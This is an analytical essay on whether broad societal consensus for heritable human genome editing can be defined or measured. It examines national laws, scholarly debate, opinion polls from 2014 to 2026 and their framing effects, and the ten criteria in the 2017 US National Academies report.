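The Global Observatory for Genome Editing, which organized the fourth summit, began as a proposal by Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Benjamin Hurlbut of Arizona State University in *Nature* in 2018. They wanted it to gather ethical and policy responses from around the world, analyze where they conflict or converge, and convene regular meetings. Such a body might notice a consensus forming between summits, but the proposal gave it no authority to end the debate. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the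 Human Genome?* also calls for broad participation, including representatives of patients, religious communities and future generations. Future generations can't choose their representatives, so anyone who speaks for them will be giving a personal view.

France has come closest to giving such exercises an official place. Its law requires a public debate before any reform on ethical and social questions raised by advances in biology and medicine. The national ethics committee then reports to parliament, which does not have to follow the outcome of the debate. According to Barlevy and colleagues, the committee uses surveys, hearings and a citizens' jury.

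### What national laws show

Legislation has a clear advantage as evidence of consensus because anyone can tell whether a law has passed. The fullest count is still the 2020 survey by Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky, Katie Hasson and Timothy Krahn, which examined 106 countries and found relevant policy documents in 96. Of these, 75 prohibited heritable editing, five of them with exceptions. The documents in the other 21 did not prohibit it, but no country explicitly permitted it. *Recent Developments in the Regulation of Heritable Human Genome Editing*, a 2024 review, still relied on this survey.

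The 96 sets of documents include treaties, statutes, codes and guidelines, and breaking a guideline does not carry the penalties of breaking a statute. After the count, China made implanting an edited embryo a crime in 2021, and South Africa issued an ethics guideline in 2024 that seemed to open a path to heritable gene editing, then withdrew it and turned to a national consultation.

A 2014 survey of 39 countries found legal bans in 25 and bans through guidelines in four. Baylis cited it in a 2019 essay in a National Academies magazine, where she distinguished political consensus from scientific and societal consensus. She concluded that if there was a political consensus, it was for prohibition. Scientists were divided, with some wanting a moratorium and others a way forward, and people still had to build a consensus of society as a whole.

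Also in 2019, Lander, Baylis and 16 co-authors described in *Nature* how a country might move from prohibiting heritable gene editing to permitting it. Four of the 18 had signed the 2015 statement. Each country would commit to a moratorium for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a government that wanted to allow a particular use would announce its intention, discuss it internationally, and evaluate the technical and ethical issues. It would also have to find broad societal consensus both on whether to edit the germline at all and on the particular use. This plan finally specified who would judge that consensus, the national authorities. A simple majority would not be enough, but the 18 did not say what would be.

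In *Heritable genome editing and cognitive biases*, law professor Macintosh (2022) applies the plan to the United States and explains that Congress could pass a five-year moratorium but could not require a two-thirds vote to repeal it, because one Congress cannot bind the next without a constitutional amendment. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium by ordinary majority or let it expire. Senate rules require 60 of 100 votes to end a filibuster, which would make repeal harder but would not stop the moratorium from expiring.

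Macintosh proposed a political substitute, in which members of Congress could promise to keep the moratorium until polls showed strong support for ending it. But Macintosh set no threshold for strong support. In the polls Macintosh cites, roughly two-thirds of Americans favor editing to prevent serious disease, which would meet a 60 percent threshold but not a 75 percent one. The remaining third also gets no hearing in a poll, and for Baylis that hearing was the whole point of consensus.

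### Whether consensus is possible, or necessary

R. Alta Charo, a law professor who had co-chaired the 2017 National Academies committee, thought the condition required something that could not exist. Charo asked whether consensus would mean a majority and whether someone would measure it by polling or by voting, and called a global consensus "simply impossible". Baylis answered in the essay for the National Academies' magazine that people already spoke as if there was one. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that he had created the first gene-edited babies, many critics accused him of violating an international consensus.

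That reply is weak. Agreement that He was wrong to carry out one badly run experiment is little evidence of whether people could ever agree to a good one. Baylis herself had complained a few paragraphs earlier that these critics kept shifting between meanings of "consensus". She may be right that some scientists resist the condition because they'd have to share power with the public, but that doesn't help anyone measure consensus.

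Charo objected to letting the public's failure to agree stop a country from going ahead, not to public involvement itself. The paper by Barlevy and colleagues, which Charo co-wrote, recommends repeated public deliberation to shape the technology's direction.

Writing for the Hastings Center, Chapman argued from pluralism. People disagree about embryos, disability and enhancement for religious and cultural reasons, and they don't all have the same chance to be heard. Chapman expected governments, investors, scientists and well-funded groups to have the most influence regardless of what anyone said about consensus. Chapman still wanted public engagement, but thought scientists should stop promising that it would lead to agreement.

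Baylis replied to Chapman with two precedents, the ban on reproductive cloning and the 14-day rule, which bars researchers from growing human embryos in the lab for more than 14 days. The 14-day rule is the better precedent because people disagreed deeply about embryo research and still ended up with a stable limit. Barlevy and colleagues recount that a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the rule in 1984, after receiving 695 submissions from the public and some 300 from organizations and individuals working in the field, and that more than a dozen countries later wrote it into law. According to Iltis and colleagues, a US ethics board had recommended the same limit earlier, after 11 hearings in nine cities.

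But Parliament adopted the 14-day rule by a vote, and many of the outvoted opponents of embryo research never accepted it. The rule may be a better example of legislation after wide consultation than of consensus as Baylis defines it. Both precedents are also agreements to restrict something, whereas the 2015 condition requires an agreement to go ahead, which *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (2025) calls "a consensus in favor of it". Macintosh adds that the 2015 condition favors the status quo, because a moratorium prevents the healthy births that might change people's minds, as births through IVF once did.

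In the same reply, Baylis described consensus as a fragile balance that new events can upset, forcing people to negotiate again. Kaan, Xafis and colleagues (2021), in *Germline genome editing*, use a related phrase, "informed adaptive consensus", for an alternative they weigh against a moratorium and binding law. If consensus can lapse, a single ruling is not enough, and someone has to keep checking after the first children are born. Withdrawing permission would protect later embryos but would not remove the changes that those children already carry and may pass on.

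Carolyn Neuhaus, a scholar at the Hastings Center, questioned whether consensus was worth wanting. In the center's *Should We Edit the Human Germline?*, written after the 2018 Hong Kong summit, Neuhaus argued that the summits had been working toward a compromise. Scientists were provisionally agreeing to follow certain rules in good faith, without needing to share a moral view. Neuhaus also thought organizers of public events might do better to stir up disagreement, since engagement that aims to win acceptance for heritable editing is "advertising". This seems right about the events Neuhaus saw, which included a workshop for high school students. But Neuhaus's argument leaves open what the rest of society is owed if the compromise is only among scientists.

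In an essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Erler asked why heritable editing should need more than a democratic majority when societies do not require a consensus before allowing research on embryonic stem cells or artificial intelligence. The usual answer is that the change can be inherited and the human genome belongs to everyone. That answer has some force, but people who accept it still have to explain why a democracy may settle other irreversible questions by ordinary vote.

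Erler would nonetheless let scientists adopt the condition for themselves. A profession can refuse to do what the law allows, and it might win public trust by waiting for a supermajority. This avoids the constitutional difficulty, since no legislature has to entrench the condition. Scientists would then judge whether the public was ready, unless they agreed in advance to accept someone else's count.

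## What opinion surveys show and how they have been used

Opinion polls are the easiest way to count public views on heritable gene editing. Since the 2015 summit, American polls on editing babies' genes to avoid serious disease have ranged from 65 percent against to 72 percent in favor. Those two results came less than two and a half years apart, so public opinion probably did not swing that far. Much of the gap comes from how the pollsters described the procedure and what they asked people to judge.

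### American polls since 2014

The first poll after the summit was *The Public and Genetic Editing, Testing, and Therapy* (2016), by the health news site STAT and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. In January 2016 interviewers telephoned 1,000 adults and asked 520 of them about editing, after reading out arguments on both sides. The case for editing was that some scientists thought parents should be able to prevent diseases such as Huntington's, and some people thought parents should also be able to choose intelligence or looks. The case against was that scientists called it an unsafe experiment that might do irreversible harm and create genetic "haves" and "have nots". Of those asked, 26 percent wanted it to be legal to change unborn babies' genes to reduce their risk of serious disease, and 65 percent wanted it to be illegal. Including the choice of intelligence or looks in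 the case for editing probably lowered support.

In spring 2018 the Pew Research Center, a polling organization in Washington, asked 2,537 adults whether changing a baby's genetic characteristics was an appropriate use of medical technology or took technology too far. For treating a serious disease the baby would have at birth, 72 percent chose "appropriate" (*Public Views of Gene Editing for Babies Depend on How It Would Be Used*, 2018).

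Dietram Scheufele, a communication researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and his colleagues had reported similar results in *Science* in 2017. They asked Americans separately about somatic and germline editing, for therapy and for enhancement. About two-thirds expressed at least some support for therapy and one-third for enhancement, according to BioEdge's *Survey: most Americans support editing the human genome*.

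The AP-NORC Center, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 1,067 adults in mid-December 2018, about three weeks after He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies. VOA Learning English reported that 71 percent approved of editing to prevent fatal diseases such as cystic fibrosis and 65 percent to prevent conditions such as blindness, while 66 percent opposed using it to change intelligence or athletic ability. The 71 percent figure is almost the same as Pew's from before the scandal. PBS's *Most Americans support gene editing to protect babies, poll finds* reported that 85 percent thought side effects, such as an edit in the wrong place, were at least somewhat likely.

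The newest American survey, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Human Gene Editing* (2026), by Renner, Zhu and colleagues, including Scheufele, questioned 2,517 adults online in October 2025. Respondents first read that germline edits pass automatically to a person's children and grandchildren, and that the technique can treat diseases and enhance traits. They then rated general moral statements. Forty-five percent agreed at least somewhat that it is wrong to edit the germline "regardless of the potential benefits", while 32 percent disagreed. Forty-eight percent agreed that humanity should not have this power at all.

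| Fieldwork | Pollster | What respondents judged | For | Against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | Pew Research Center | Reducing a baby's risk of serious diseases | 46% | 50% |
| January 2016 | STAT and Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health | Legalizing it to reduce the risk of serious diseases | 26% | 65% |
| 2016 | Pew Research Center | Wanting it for their own baby | 48% | 50% |
| Spring 2018 | Pew Research Center | Treating a serious disease present at birth | 72% | 27% |
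| Spring 2018 | Pew Research Center | Reducing the lifetime risk of serious disease | 60% | 38% |
| Spring 2018 | Pew Research Center | Making a baby more intelligent | 19% | 80% |
| 2021 | Pew Research Center | Wanting it for their own baby, to reduce disease risk | 48% | 49% |
| October 2025 | Renner and colleagues | Whether editing the germline is wrong whatever the benefits | 32% | 45% |

The rows of the table can't be read as a trend. Pew warns that its 2014 and 2016 results are not directly comparable with those of 2018, because it changed the wording and in some cases the method. Answers to similar questions, which are fairer to compare, have changed very little. Americans were evenly split in both 2016 and 2021 on whether they would want editing for their own baby. Parents of children under 18 were more reluctant both times, with 39 percent in favor and 59 percent against in 2016,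 and 42 percent in favor and 55 percent against in 2021. In Britain, 53 percent supported editing embryos to prevent severe disease in 2022 and 52 percent in 2026.

Renner and colleagues at Wisconsin asked a different question from Pew and AP-NORC, so their 2025 result doesn't necessarily show that Americans have turned against editing. Pew and AP-NORC named a disease and asked whether editing was acceptable for it. This is close to George Daley's view that the 2015 condition called for a search for the right indications. Renner and colleagues asked whether people should edit the germline at all, which is where Françoise Baylis wanted the discussion to begin. Americans lean yes on the first question and no on the second. Which result counts as public opinion on heritable editing depends on the dispute between these two views, which the organizing committee never settled.

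### Twenty countries and two Pew questions

Pew published its largest survey on the subject, *Biotechnology Research Viewed With Caution Globally* (Funk, Tyson and colleagues, 2020), in December 2020. Interviewers questioned adults in 20 countries between October 2019 and March 2020, mostly by telephone and sometimes face to face. Pew summarized the answers as medians, the middle figure when the countries' results are ranked.

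In a Pew survey, a median of 63 percent called scientific research on gene editing "to change people's genetic characteristics" a misuse of technology, but a median of 69 percent called it appropriate to alter a baby's genes "to TREAT a serious disease or condition" present at birth. A campaigner and a fertility clinic could therefore each quote the survey accurately for opposite purposes.

Center for Genetics and Society's *A Misleading Poll on Human Genetic Technologies* calls the pair a "glaring contradiction". That seems too strong, because a person can distrust research that alters people for no stated reason and still want a sick baby treated. The advocacy group has a better point about the word "baby". Someone who hears of treating a baby may picture a doctor with a newborn, which would be somatic editing, and Pew did not explain the difference. Pew also did not mention that couples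 can usually avoid passing on a disease by testing embryos. People who knew that might have seen less need for editing, though the survey cannot show how many would have changed their answer.

Opinion was much less divided on enhancement. A median of 82 percent thought it a misuse of technology to make a baby more intelligent. According to a BioEdge article on embryo screening, a 2016 survey of people in 185 countries found only 18 percent in favor of gene editing for intelligence.

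There are far fewer data from some of the countries where heritable editing is most likely to matter. Howell, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We (Not) Know About Global Views of Human Gene Editing?*, wrote about "blind spots" in what is known of opinion around the world. A 2026 study included more than 2,000 people in China and the United States, but it was about choosing embryos rather than editing them. According to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *People say they would not want to test embryos for traits* (2026), most participants were more comfortable testing embryos for a disease than for a trait such as low IQ. That difference largely disappeared when the researchers gave them the test results and asked them to pick an embryo.

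That is some reason to doubt how firm the line against enhancement is. However, the researchers asked about avoiding low IQ, whereas earlier studies asked about selecting for high IQ. The researchers think this change of wording may account for much of the gap, as the Uehiro Oxford Institute acknowledges. They also recruited the sample through an online platform for research volunteers, so the sample is weak evidence about either country as a whole.

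### Why the answers vary

Support for gene editing depends most on its stated purpose. In a 2018 survey, Pew asked the same people about different uses, and 72 percent supported editing to treat disease, while 19 percent supported it to raise intelligence.

Mentioning experiments on embryos has nearly as large an effect in the United States. When Pew asked the same 2,537 people to suppose that developing the technique would involve testing on human embryos, 65 percent said it would take technology too far and 33 percent found it appropriate. Since 72 percent had approved of the treatment, at least 37 percent (72 + 65 − 100) must have approved of it but rejected the embryo testing, and no more than 33 percent can have accepted both. Approving of one and rejecting the other is hard to combine, though someone might consistently use a treatment while disapproving of how researchers developed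 it, as some people do with vaccines. But nobody can meet the 2015 safety condition without experiments on embryos, so a majority of Americans supported the treatment while a majority also opposed a step needed to develop it.

In AP-NORC's 2018 poll, *Human Genetic Engineering*, 48 percent of respondents opposed federal funding for testing gene editing on embryos and 26 percent favored it.

Religion accounts for much of the division. Pew counted people as highly religious if they attended services weekly, prayed daily and called religion very important to them. Of this group, 57 percent approved of editing to treat a disease present at birth, compared with 82 percent of the least religious. Only 11 percent accepted embryo testing, compared with 55 percent of the least religious. Believers were also less supportive in the 20-country survey, and Christianity Today (2020) noted that the gap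 was biggest in the United States. Global and national averages would not show these differences. Women were also more cautious than men, with 24 percent accepting embryo testing compared with 43 percent of men.

People who know more about science or gene editing are more likely to support its use against disease, but Pew's analysis gives reason to doubt that informing the public would raise support. In 2018, 86 percent of people who scored high on Pew's science quiz approved of treating a disease present at birth, against 58 percent of those who scored low. In the STAT and Harvard poll, 41 percent of people who had heard something about the debate wanted editing for disease legalized, against 20 percent of others. But Pew found that among highly religious people, science knowledge made no difference to views on reducing a baby's lifetime risk of disease. People who had heard a lot about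 gene editing were more likely than others to expect medical advances from it, and also more likely to expect inequality and immoral uses.

The National Academies committee warned in 2017 that there was very little evidence that better-informed citizens are more accepting of new technologies. An Australian survey may even be evidence of the opposite. A critic quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Public confused and divided about genetically engineering diseases out of babies* (2020) noted that people with professional or personal knowledge of genetics were less supportive than others.

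Many respondents are also forming a view as they answer. In early 2016, 69 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about changing babies' genes. In the 2018 Pew survey, only about one percent gave no answer to the question about treating disease, but in 2021, when Pew asked about reducing babies' risk of disease, 39 percent said they were not sure. The subject had not become more obscure in between, but people who are unsure will still choose between two answers if a pollster offers only two. A good part of the majority in such a poll may therefore be a first reaction that a conversation or a news story could change.

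### One survey and three thresholds

The newest multi-country data come from Progress Educational Trust's *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* (2026). The trust, a British charity that promotes public discussion of genetics and infertility, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey people aged 16 to 75 online in February 2026. Ipsos surveyed 8,688 people, more than 2,000 each in the UK, the Netherlands, Spain and Italy. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology (ESHRE) supported the work.

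Ipsos told respondents that genome editing changes sections of DNA, then asked how much they supported or opposed using it in embryos that would be placed in a womb, "to help eliminate a severe or life-threatening condition" such as cystic fibrosis in the child.

| Country | Support | Oppose | Neither | Don't know or no answer | Support among those who took a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
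| UK | 52% | 16% | 17% | 15% | 76% |
| Netherlands | 55% | 22% | 15% | 8% | 71% |
| Spain | 53% | 12% | 21% | 14% | 82% |
| Italy | 46% | 18% | 16% | 19% | 72% |

The last column is the percentage who supported divided by the percentage who took a side. In the UK, 52 percent supported and 16 percent opposed, so 68 percent took a side and the figure is 52/68, or 76 percent.

If consensus means a majority across the four countries together, editing meets the condition, since the four support figures average 51.5 percent. Weighting the countries by population lowers the average to just under 51 percent, because Italy has about three times as many people as the Netherlands. That is still a majority, but sampling error alone could account for it.

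A stricter rule would require two-thirds support in every country. If everyone surveyed is counted, editing falls short in all four, by more than ten points even in the Netherlands. But a government could reasonably leave out people who gave no opinion, just as elections don't count people who don't vote, and support would then be above two-thirds in all four.

The third rule, that no large minority may be opposed, depends on what counts as "large." If the threshold is a quarter of the population, all four countries pass. At a fifth the Netherlands fails, and at 15 percent only Spain passes. Leaving out people without an opinion, as before, raises opposition to 24 percent in the UK, 29 in the Netherlands, 18 in Spain and 28 in Italy, so the Netherlands and Italy fail even at a quarter. On the second rule, the same exclusion turns a failure into a pass.

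The data in these cases were not manipulated, but a supporter and an opponent could each choose a defensible rule after seeing the results, so the threshold would have to be set beforehand. The Netherlands had both the highest support and the highest opposition because fewer people there were undecided. If public discussion helps people make up their minds, it could increase both numbers, and a rule about opposition would then penalize a country for holding the discussion.

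Support also depends on what the editing is for. When Ipsos asked about a common, manageable condition such as asthma, support was between 37 and 45 percent, so no country had a majority in favor, and opposition reached 30 percent in the Netherlands. Ipsos's example of a severe condition, cystic fibrosis, is also awkward because nearly all carrier couples can already use embryo testing to have an unaffected child. Ipsos did not mention this, or that the child's descendants would inherit the change.

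### Who cites polls, and for what

Harvard and STAT presented their 2016 results as "largely in line" with the organizing committee's conclusions. The committee could not have relied on that poll, because the interviews took place after the summit, but the results did show some public support for its caution. However, a majority of the public in early 2016 wanted something closer to a ban, which the committee had declined to call for.

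In July 2026 survey results favoured supporters of embryo research. The Progress Educational Trust called the level of support "heartening". ESHRE's press release, *European survey reveals broad support for fertility care*, includes genome editing in that "broad support", although support in Italy was below half. The chief executive of Care Fertility, a chain of British clinics, found the support for editing "particularly striking", according to Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to European survey on fertility care*. All three work in or alongside reproductive medicine, but the trust published the full question wording and the share of undecided people, so anyone can check its claim.

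Researchers quoted by the Science Media Centre were more guarded. Norah Fogarty, who studies embryos at King's College London, said public enthusiasm had "run ahead of the evidence", because laboratories were still finding unintended mutations and mosaicism. She was surprised that more people supported editing for pregnancies than for the research that must precede it (52 versus 48 percent in the UK). Alena Pance of the University of Hertfordshire wondered whether respondents had received any background information. Christophe Galichet of University College London noted that respondents had not been asked about enhancement.

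Two of these researchers drew different conclusions from the survey's answers on the 14-day limit for growing embryos. Ying Cheong, a professor of reproductive medicine, thought regulators had "a clear public mandate" to revisit the rule. Naomi Moris of the Francis Crick Institute thought the answers showed that public dialogue was needed before any policy change. About a quarter of British respondents had no view on the limit, so Moris's reading seems safer.

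Campaigners against heritable editing mostly cite polls to dispute them. The Center for Genetics and Society, which has collected results going back to 1986, accepts that Pew's 20-country survey fits the general pattern. But it complains that a confusing poll misleads a debate in which everyone assumes that an informed public will have a say. A critic quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project objected more harshly to the Australian survey, calling it a survey by advocates of germline editing. The critic also faulted a news headline for presenting some support for medical uses as a sign that the public "may be ready for gene-edited babies".

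Members of the National Academies committee that reported in 2017 gave polls a modest role, describing surveys and focus groups in *Scientific American* as ways for scientists to listen before public engagement begins. They said engagement was "not a box that we need to check". Interviewers for SIENNA, a European research project, telephoned 1,000 people in each of 11 countries in 2019 for its *Societal acceptance and awareness surveys*. The project's coordinator, Philip Brey, wrote in the foreword that the results could inform policy questions but did not answer them.

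Even a lopsided poll could not directly determine an American decision. The 2017 committee noted that the FDA judges medical products on risk and benefit and cannot refuse one because many people think its purpose immoral. Only a legislature could do that. A majority of the public may also prefer to leave the decision to experts, like those who wrote the consensus condition. In 2016, 53 percent of Americans said scientists, doctors and other technical experts should decide whether to allow changes to babies' genes, and 9 percent chose government officials. In 2025, half of the respondents in the Wisconsin survey wanted future debate to focus more on the science than on the public's values, and a quarter wanted the reverse.

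Polls are most useful for showing that consensus is absent. In country after country, about 80 percent of respondents oppose editing for intelligence, so nobody can honestly claim broad agreement in favor of that use. Polls are much weaker evidence that consensus exists, because the 2015 wording concerns "the proposed application", whereas pollsters ask about broad categories, usually without describing the alternatives and risks that an actual proposal would have to set out.

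The standard Baylis defended also depends on what the losing side does. Ipsos did not ask the 22 percent of Dutch respondents who opposed editing whether they could live with a law that allowed it, though a future survey could. Renner and colleagues came closest, asking respondents to imagine a party where most people disagreed with them about gene editing. About 79 percent placed themselves in the upper half of a ten-point scale for willingness to listen to a different opinion. This is encouraging, though people tend to rate themselves too favorably on such questions.

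Polls on IVF support Macintosh's point that healthy births can change minds. According to BioEdge, most Americans objected to IVF in a 1969 Harris poll, but more than 60 percent supported it in 1978, a month after the first IVF birth. A sick gene-edited child could just as easily turn opinion against heritable editing.

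## The 2017 US National Academies report and its ten criteria

On 14 February 2017, fourteen months after the Washington summit, the two American academies that had helped to host it published *Human Genome Editing*. The report concluded that regulators could one day allow trials of heritable editing under ten conditions, which did not include broad societal consensus.

### Who wrote it

The National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Medicine appointed the committee without the Chinese Academy of Sciences or Britain's Royal Society. The National Academies' press release for the report, *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017), lists sponsors including the US military's research agency DARPA, the Wellcome Trust, two American foundations and the FDA. Congress had forbidden the FDA to review trials of heritable editing, which the committee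 was advising on.

The National Academies listed 22 committee members, a little over half of them biologists or physicians. The others included lawyers, a bioethicist, the communication researcher Dietram Scheufele, a manager at an investment firm, and Sharon Terry, who ran the patient advocacy network Genetic Alliance. R. Alta Charo, the law professor who later called a global consensus impossible, chaired the committee with Richard Hynes, a cancer biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Only two members, Robin Lovell-Badge and Duanqing Pei, had also signed the 2015 statement.

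The academies sent the draft to twelve reviewers, at least two of whom had reason to be skeptical. Fyodor Urnov had co-written the 2015 comment "Don't edit the human germ line", and Benjamin Hurlbut would soon propose a global observatory to widen the debate. But the academies did not ask the reviewers to endorse the conclusions.

The report's first chapter lists the seven questions the committee had to answer. None was about whether a societal consensus existed or how to build one. The sixth was what principles might help determine whether gene editing in people should go forward, and for which uses, so the members were free to take up the question that Françoise Baylis thought should come first.

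### The recommendation and its ten parts

The committee recommended that trials of heritable editing "should be permitted only within a robust and effective regulatory framework" with ten features. It wrote that trials called for caution, "but caution does not mean they must be prohibited". The press release also includes the blunter statement that heritable editing "is not ready to be tried in humans".

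The 2015 committee had said that heritable gene editing would be "irresponsible" unless two things changed, but it never said that meeting those conditions would be enough. The 2017 committee named limits within which editing could be "permitted". It wrote that trials "could be initiated" within those limits if researchers overcame the technical problems and the benefits were reasonable for the risks. A clinic that satisfied all ten criteria could therefore fairly claim the committee's support.

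The committee did not number the criteria. They appear here in its order, with the nearest counterpart in the 2015 statement.

| | Criterion | Nearest counterpart in 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No reasonable alternatives | Safety condition, which mentions alternatives |
| 2 | Use only to prevent a serious disease or condition | Consensus condition, which left the choice of uses to society |
| 3 | Edits only to genes that researchers have convincingly shown to cause the disease or strongly predispose people to it | Safety condition |
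| 4 | Changes only to versions of the gene that are common in the population and go with ordinary health | Safety condition |
| 5 | Credible laboratory or clinical data on risks and benefits | Safety condition |
| 6 | Rigorous oversight of participants' health during trials | Regulatory oversight |
| 7 | Plans to follow descendants for several generations while respecting their autonomy | Safety condition |
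| 8 | As much transparency as patients' privacy allows | None |
| 9 | Continued reassessment of health and social benefits and risks, with broad public input | Consensus condition, much weakened |
| 10 | Reliable ways to prevent extension to other uses | Regulatory oversight |

The press release lists only seven criteria. It merges the second and third, and leaves out transparency and the rule about common versions of a gene, which is one of the strictest.

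### The demanding criteria

The committee did not define "reasonable alternatives". Elsewhere it listed the options for couples at risk: not having children, adopting, using donated embryos, eggs or sperm, and testing embryos before transfer. If adoption counted as a reasonable alternative, hardly any trial could qualify. The committee probably meant alternatives that give both parents a genetic link to the child, since it called that link very important to many people.

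Even so, the committee didn't limit editing to the few couples who cannot have an unaffected embryo. It also described couples for whom most embryos are affected. If both partners carry a variant of BRCA1, a gene whose faulty versions raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer even in a single copy, each embryo has a one-in-four chance of being free of the variant. The chance of at least one such embryo among five is 1 − (3/4)^5, or about 76 percent. The committee gave the same one-in-four figure for couples who both carry Tay-Sachs disease. That understates their chances, because a child with one Tay-Sachs copy is healthy and three embryos in four are therefore suitable, as with cystic fibrosis.

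The committee also could not rule out that the number of couples with no unaffected embryos would grow. As treatment improves, more people with cystic fibrosis or sickle-cell disease may live long enough to have children, and some may meet a partner with the same disease through patient groups.

Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys, shows how few cases might meet the criterion. Women who know they carry the mutation can use embryo testing instead. About a third of cases come from new mutations that nobody detects until after the birth, when it is too late to edit the embryo. The committee concluded that somatic editing looked more useful for this disease at the time.

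At the launch, Leah Lowthorp of the Center for Genetics and Society asked whether a person with moral objections to embryo testing would satisfy the first criterion. According to *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report* (Lowthorp and Darnovsky, 2017), Lovell-Badge said yes. His answer fits the committee's description of editing as the "only or the most acceptable option" for some parents, but it makes eligibility depend on what the parents believe, so a couple with a three-in-four chance of a healthy embryo could qualify if they objected to the test.

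It is also doubtful that editing embryos would help such a couple. Lowthorp and Darnovsky questioned the assumption that editing would destroy fewer embryos than testing does. The committee expected clinics to screen edited embryos and transfer only those with the right change, so a couple who reject discarding embryos would face the same problem. Editing the cells that produce sperm might avoid it, because researchers could check those cells before fertilization. By 2017 researchers were using some methods of editing eggs, sperm or the cells that produce them in mice, but the methods were not yet safe and predictable enough for people.

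The committee suggested an existing FDA definition of "serious disease" as a starting point. It covers illness with a "substantial impact on day-to-day functioning" and leaves the judgment to clinicians. Many chronic conditions would qualify, because an illness need not be fatal or irreversible. The third criterion is much stricter because it requires convincing evidence about the particular gene. Asthma, for example, might be serious enough in some patients, but no single gene causes it.

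That evidence is hard to obtain. In his Scientific American response to the report, Jim Kozubek cited a 2016 finding that of 192 fairly common variants geneticists had considered harmful, only nine probably were. The committee itself advised against editing APOE4, a gene variant that clearly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, because many carriers never develop the disease and the variant may protect the liver against hepatitis C.

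The fourth criterion addresses the risk that an edit works as planned and still does harm. Researchers know a good deal about how a version of a gene behaves if millions of healthy people already have it. They don't have that evidence for a rare protective variant or a newly invented one, even when the purpose of adding it is to prevent disease. He Jiankui's 2018 attempt to disable a working gene would have failed this criterion.

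No trial can guarantee follow-up over several generations, because the children and grandchildren would not have agreed to take part, and researchers cannot compel even volunteers to keep coming back. The committee thought encouragement could be enough, because researchers have managed to follow useful numbers of children born through other reproductive technologies. Follow-up would also take a long time. If the first edited children were born in 2040 and each generation took thirty years, doctors would begin examining their grandchildren in about 2100.

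An earlier academies committee had proposed that mitochondrial replacement, which exchanges faulty mitochondria for a donor's, start with male embryos only. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so any harm would stop with the first generation. The same precaution would not work for gene editing, because men do pass on the DNA in the cell nucleus.

The list is strict, but the committee relaxed the safety condition. In 2015 the safety and efficacy issues had to be "resolved" before even a first trial. In 2017 researchers needed credible data and a reasonable balance of risk and benefit, which is close to the normal standard for trials. The committee wanted less tolerance for off-target changes than in somatic treatment, because the child has not consented and descendants could inherit a mistake, but it set no maximum rate. Relaxing the safety condition was probably sensible, given how strict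 the 2015 wording was. Baylis did not raise it in either of her 2017 responses.

The tenth criterion safeguards the other nine. The committee acknowledged that some people think no regulator could keep heritable editing limited to serious disease once it had begun. It responded that if nobody can satisfy the criteria, heritable editing "would not be permissible". It did not say how anyone could establish in advance that the mechanisms for preventing wider use were reliable. Regulators already know how to judge laboratory data and trial oversight, but judging these mechanisms would require forecasting how a society will behave in twenty years.

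### How the committee handled the 2015 statement

On page 132 the committee wrote that the summit organizers had called for "a pause of some undefined duration", and then quoted both 2015 conditions in full. The description doesn't match the quotation, because although the organizers had set no date, the pause was to last until both conditions held.

On the next page the committee turned to three other bodies. The International Society for Stem Cell Research had called attempts premature until there was more clarity on "both scientific and ethical fronts". The Hinxton Group, a self-organized international panel of experts, had listed technical problems and had also wanted to explore cultural attitudes. The French academy had supported research that was scientifically and medically justified. The committee summarized these three statements and the organizers' by saying that safety and efficacy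 were far from resolved, that nobody should make an attempt yet, and that none of the four had asked for a permanent ban. The summary is accurate, but it leaves out everything the organizers, the stem cell society and the Hinxton Group had said about society's views.

The National Academies committee quoted the condition and then passed over it. In its own conclusions, which begin directly below the quotation, it did not argue that consensus was impossible, undesirable or unnecessary. In the closing chapter, which collects all the recommendations, it mentioned consensus only to say that there was none yet on how to define enhancement.

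The committee also left the organizers' demand for agreement out of the introduction. There it summarized the summit statement as a call for more research, further deliberation and continued public discussion. In a collection of passages from around the world in favor of public debate, it represented the summit with the academy presidents' promise to give society "an informed basis for making decisions".

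Two passages in the report could have served as arguments against requiring consensus. In one, which follows the list of criteria, the committee wrote that "the pluralism of values in society" would make it surprising if everyone agreed with its recommendation. Critics of the consensus condition, including Charo, later emphasized such disagreement. But the committee was explaining why some readers would reject its advice, and it did not conclude that requiring consensus was unreasonable.

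The other passage is about Denmark, whose consensus conferences have advised parliament on new technologies since the late 1980s. A panel of 14 to 16 citizens learns about a question and writes a joint report. The National Academies committee admired how seriously Danish politicians take these reports, but it considered the need for consensus a weakness because the panel cannot record dissent. That is a reasonable objection to making agreement a goal, and it also applies to the 2015 condition, though the committee did not make that connection.

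### Public engagement instead of consensus

The committee devoted a chapter to public engagement, whose purpose, it wrote, is "not to create or increase public acceptance of emerging technologies". It rejected the idea that public controversy is always bad. It said good engagement should consider the widest possible range of effects, identify all the policy options, and be open enough for participants to regard the result as legitimate. The committee balanced these aims against the need to make decisions in reasonable time.

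The report's examples suggest a slightly different purpose for engagement. To show what happens without it, the committee cited genetically modified crops, where an early failure to involve the public had arguably done "irreparable damage" to the field. It mentioned a fall of nearly 10 percent in the value of Monsanto's stock and delays to golden rice, a crop that could reduce vitamin A deficiency. Public hostility caused these harms, so a reader could easily conclude that engagement is meant to prevent it.

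Legal limits on the FDA largely determine what public input could achieve in the United States. The agency cannot refuse a product because people consider its purpose immoral, but it does make value judgments when it weighs risks against benefits. The committee therefore wanted a public discussion "now" about how much weight those risks and benefits deserve, so that the FDA could use the answers later. Whether heritable editing is wrong in itself was a matter for legislatures and for the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a federal panel that discussed new kinds of gene therapy in open meetings. But the committee noted in another chapter that the panel's policy was not to review heritable editing, so in practice the moral question would have gone to Congress, which had answered it with a budget rider.

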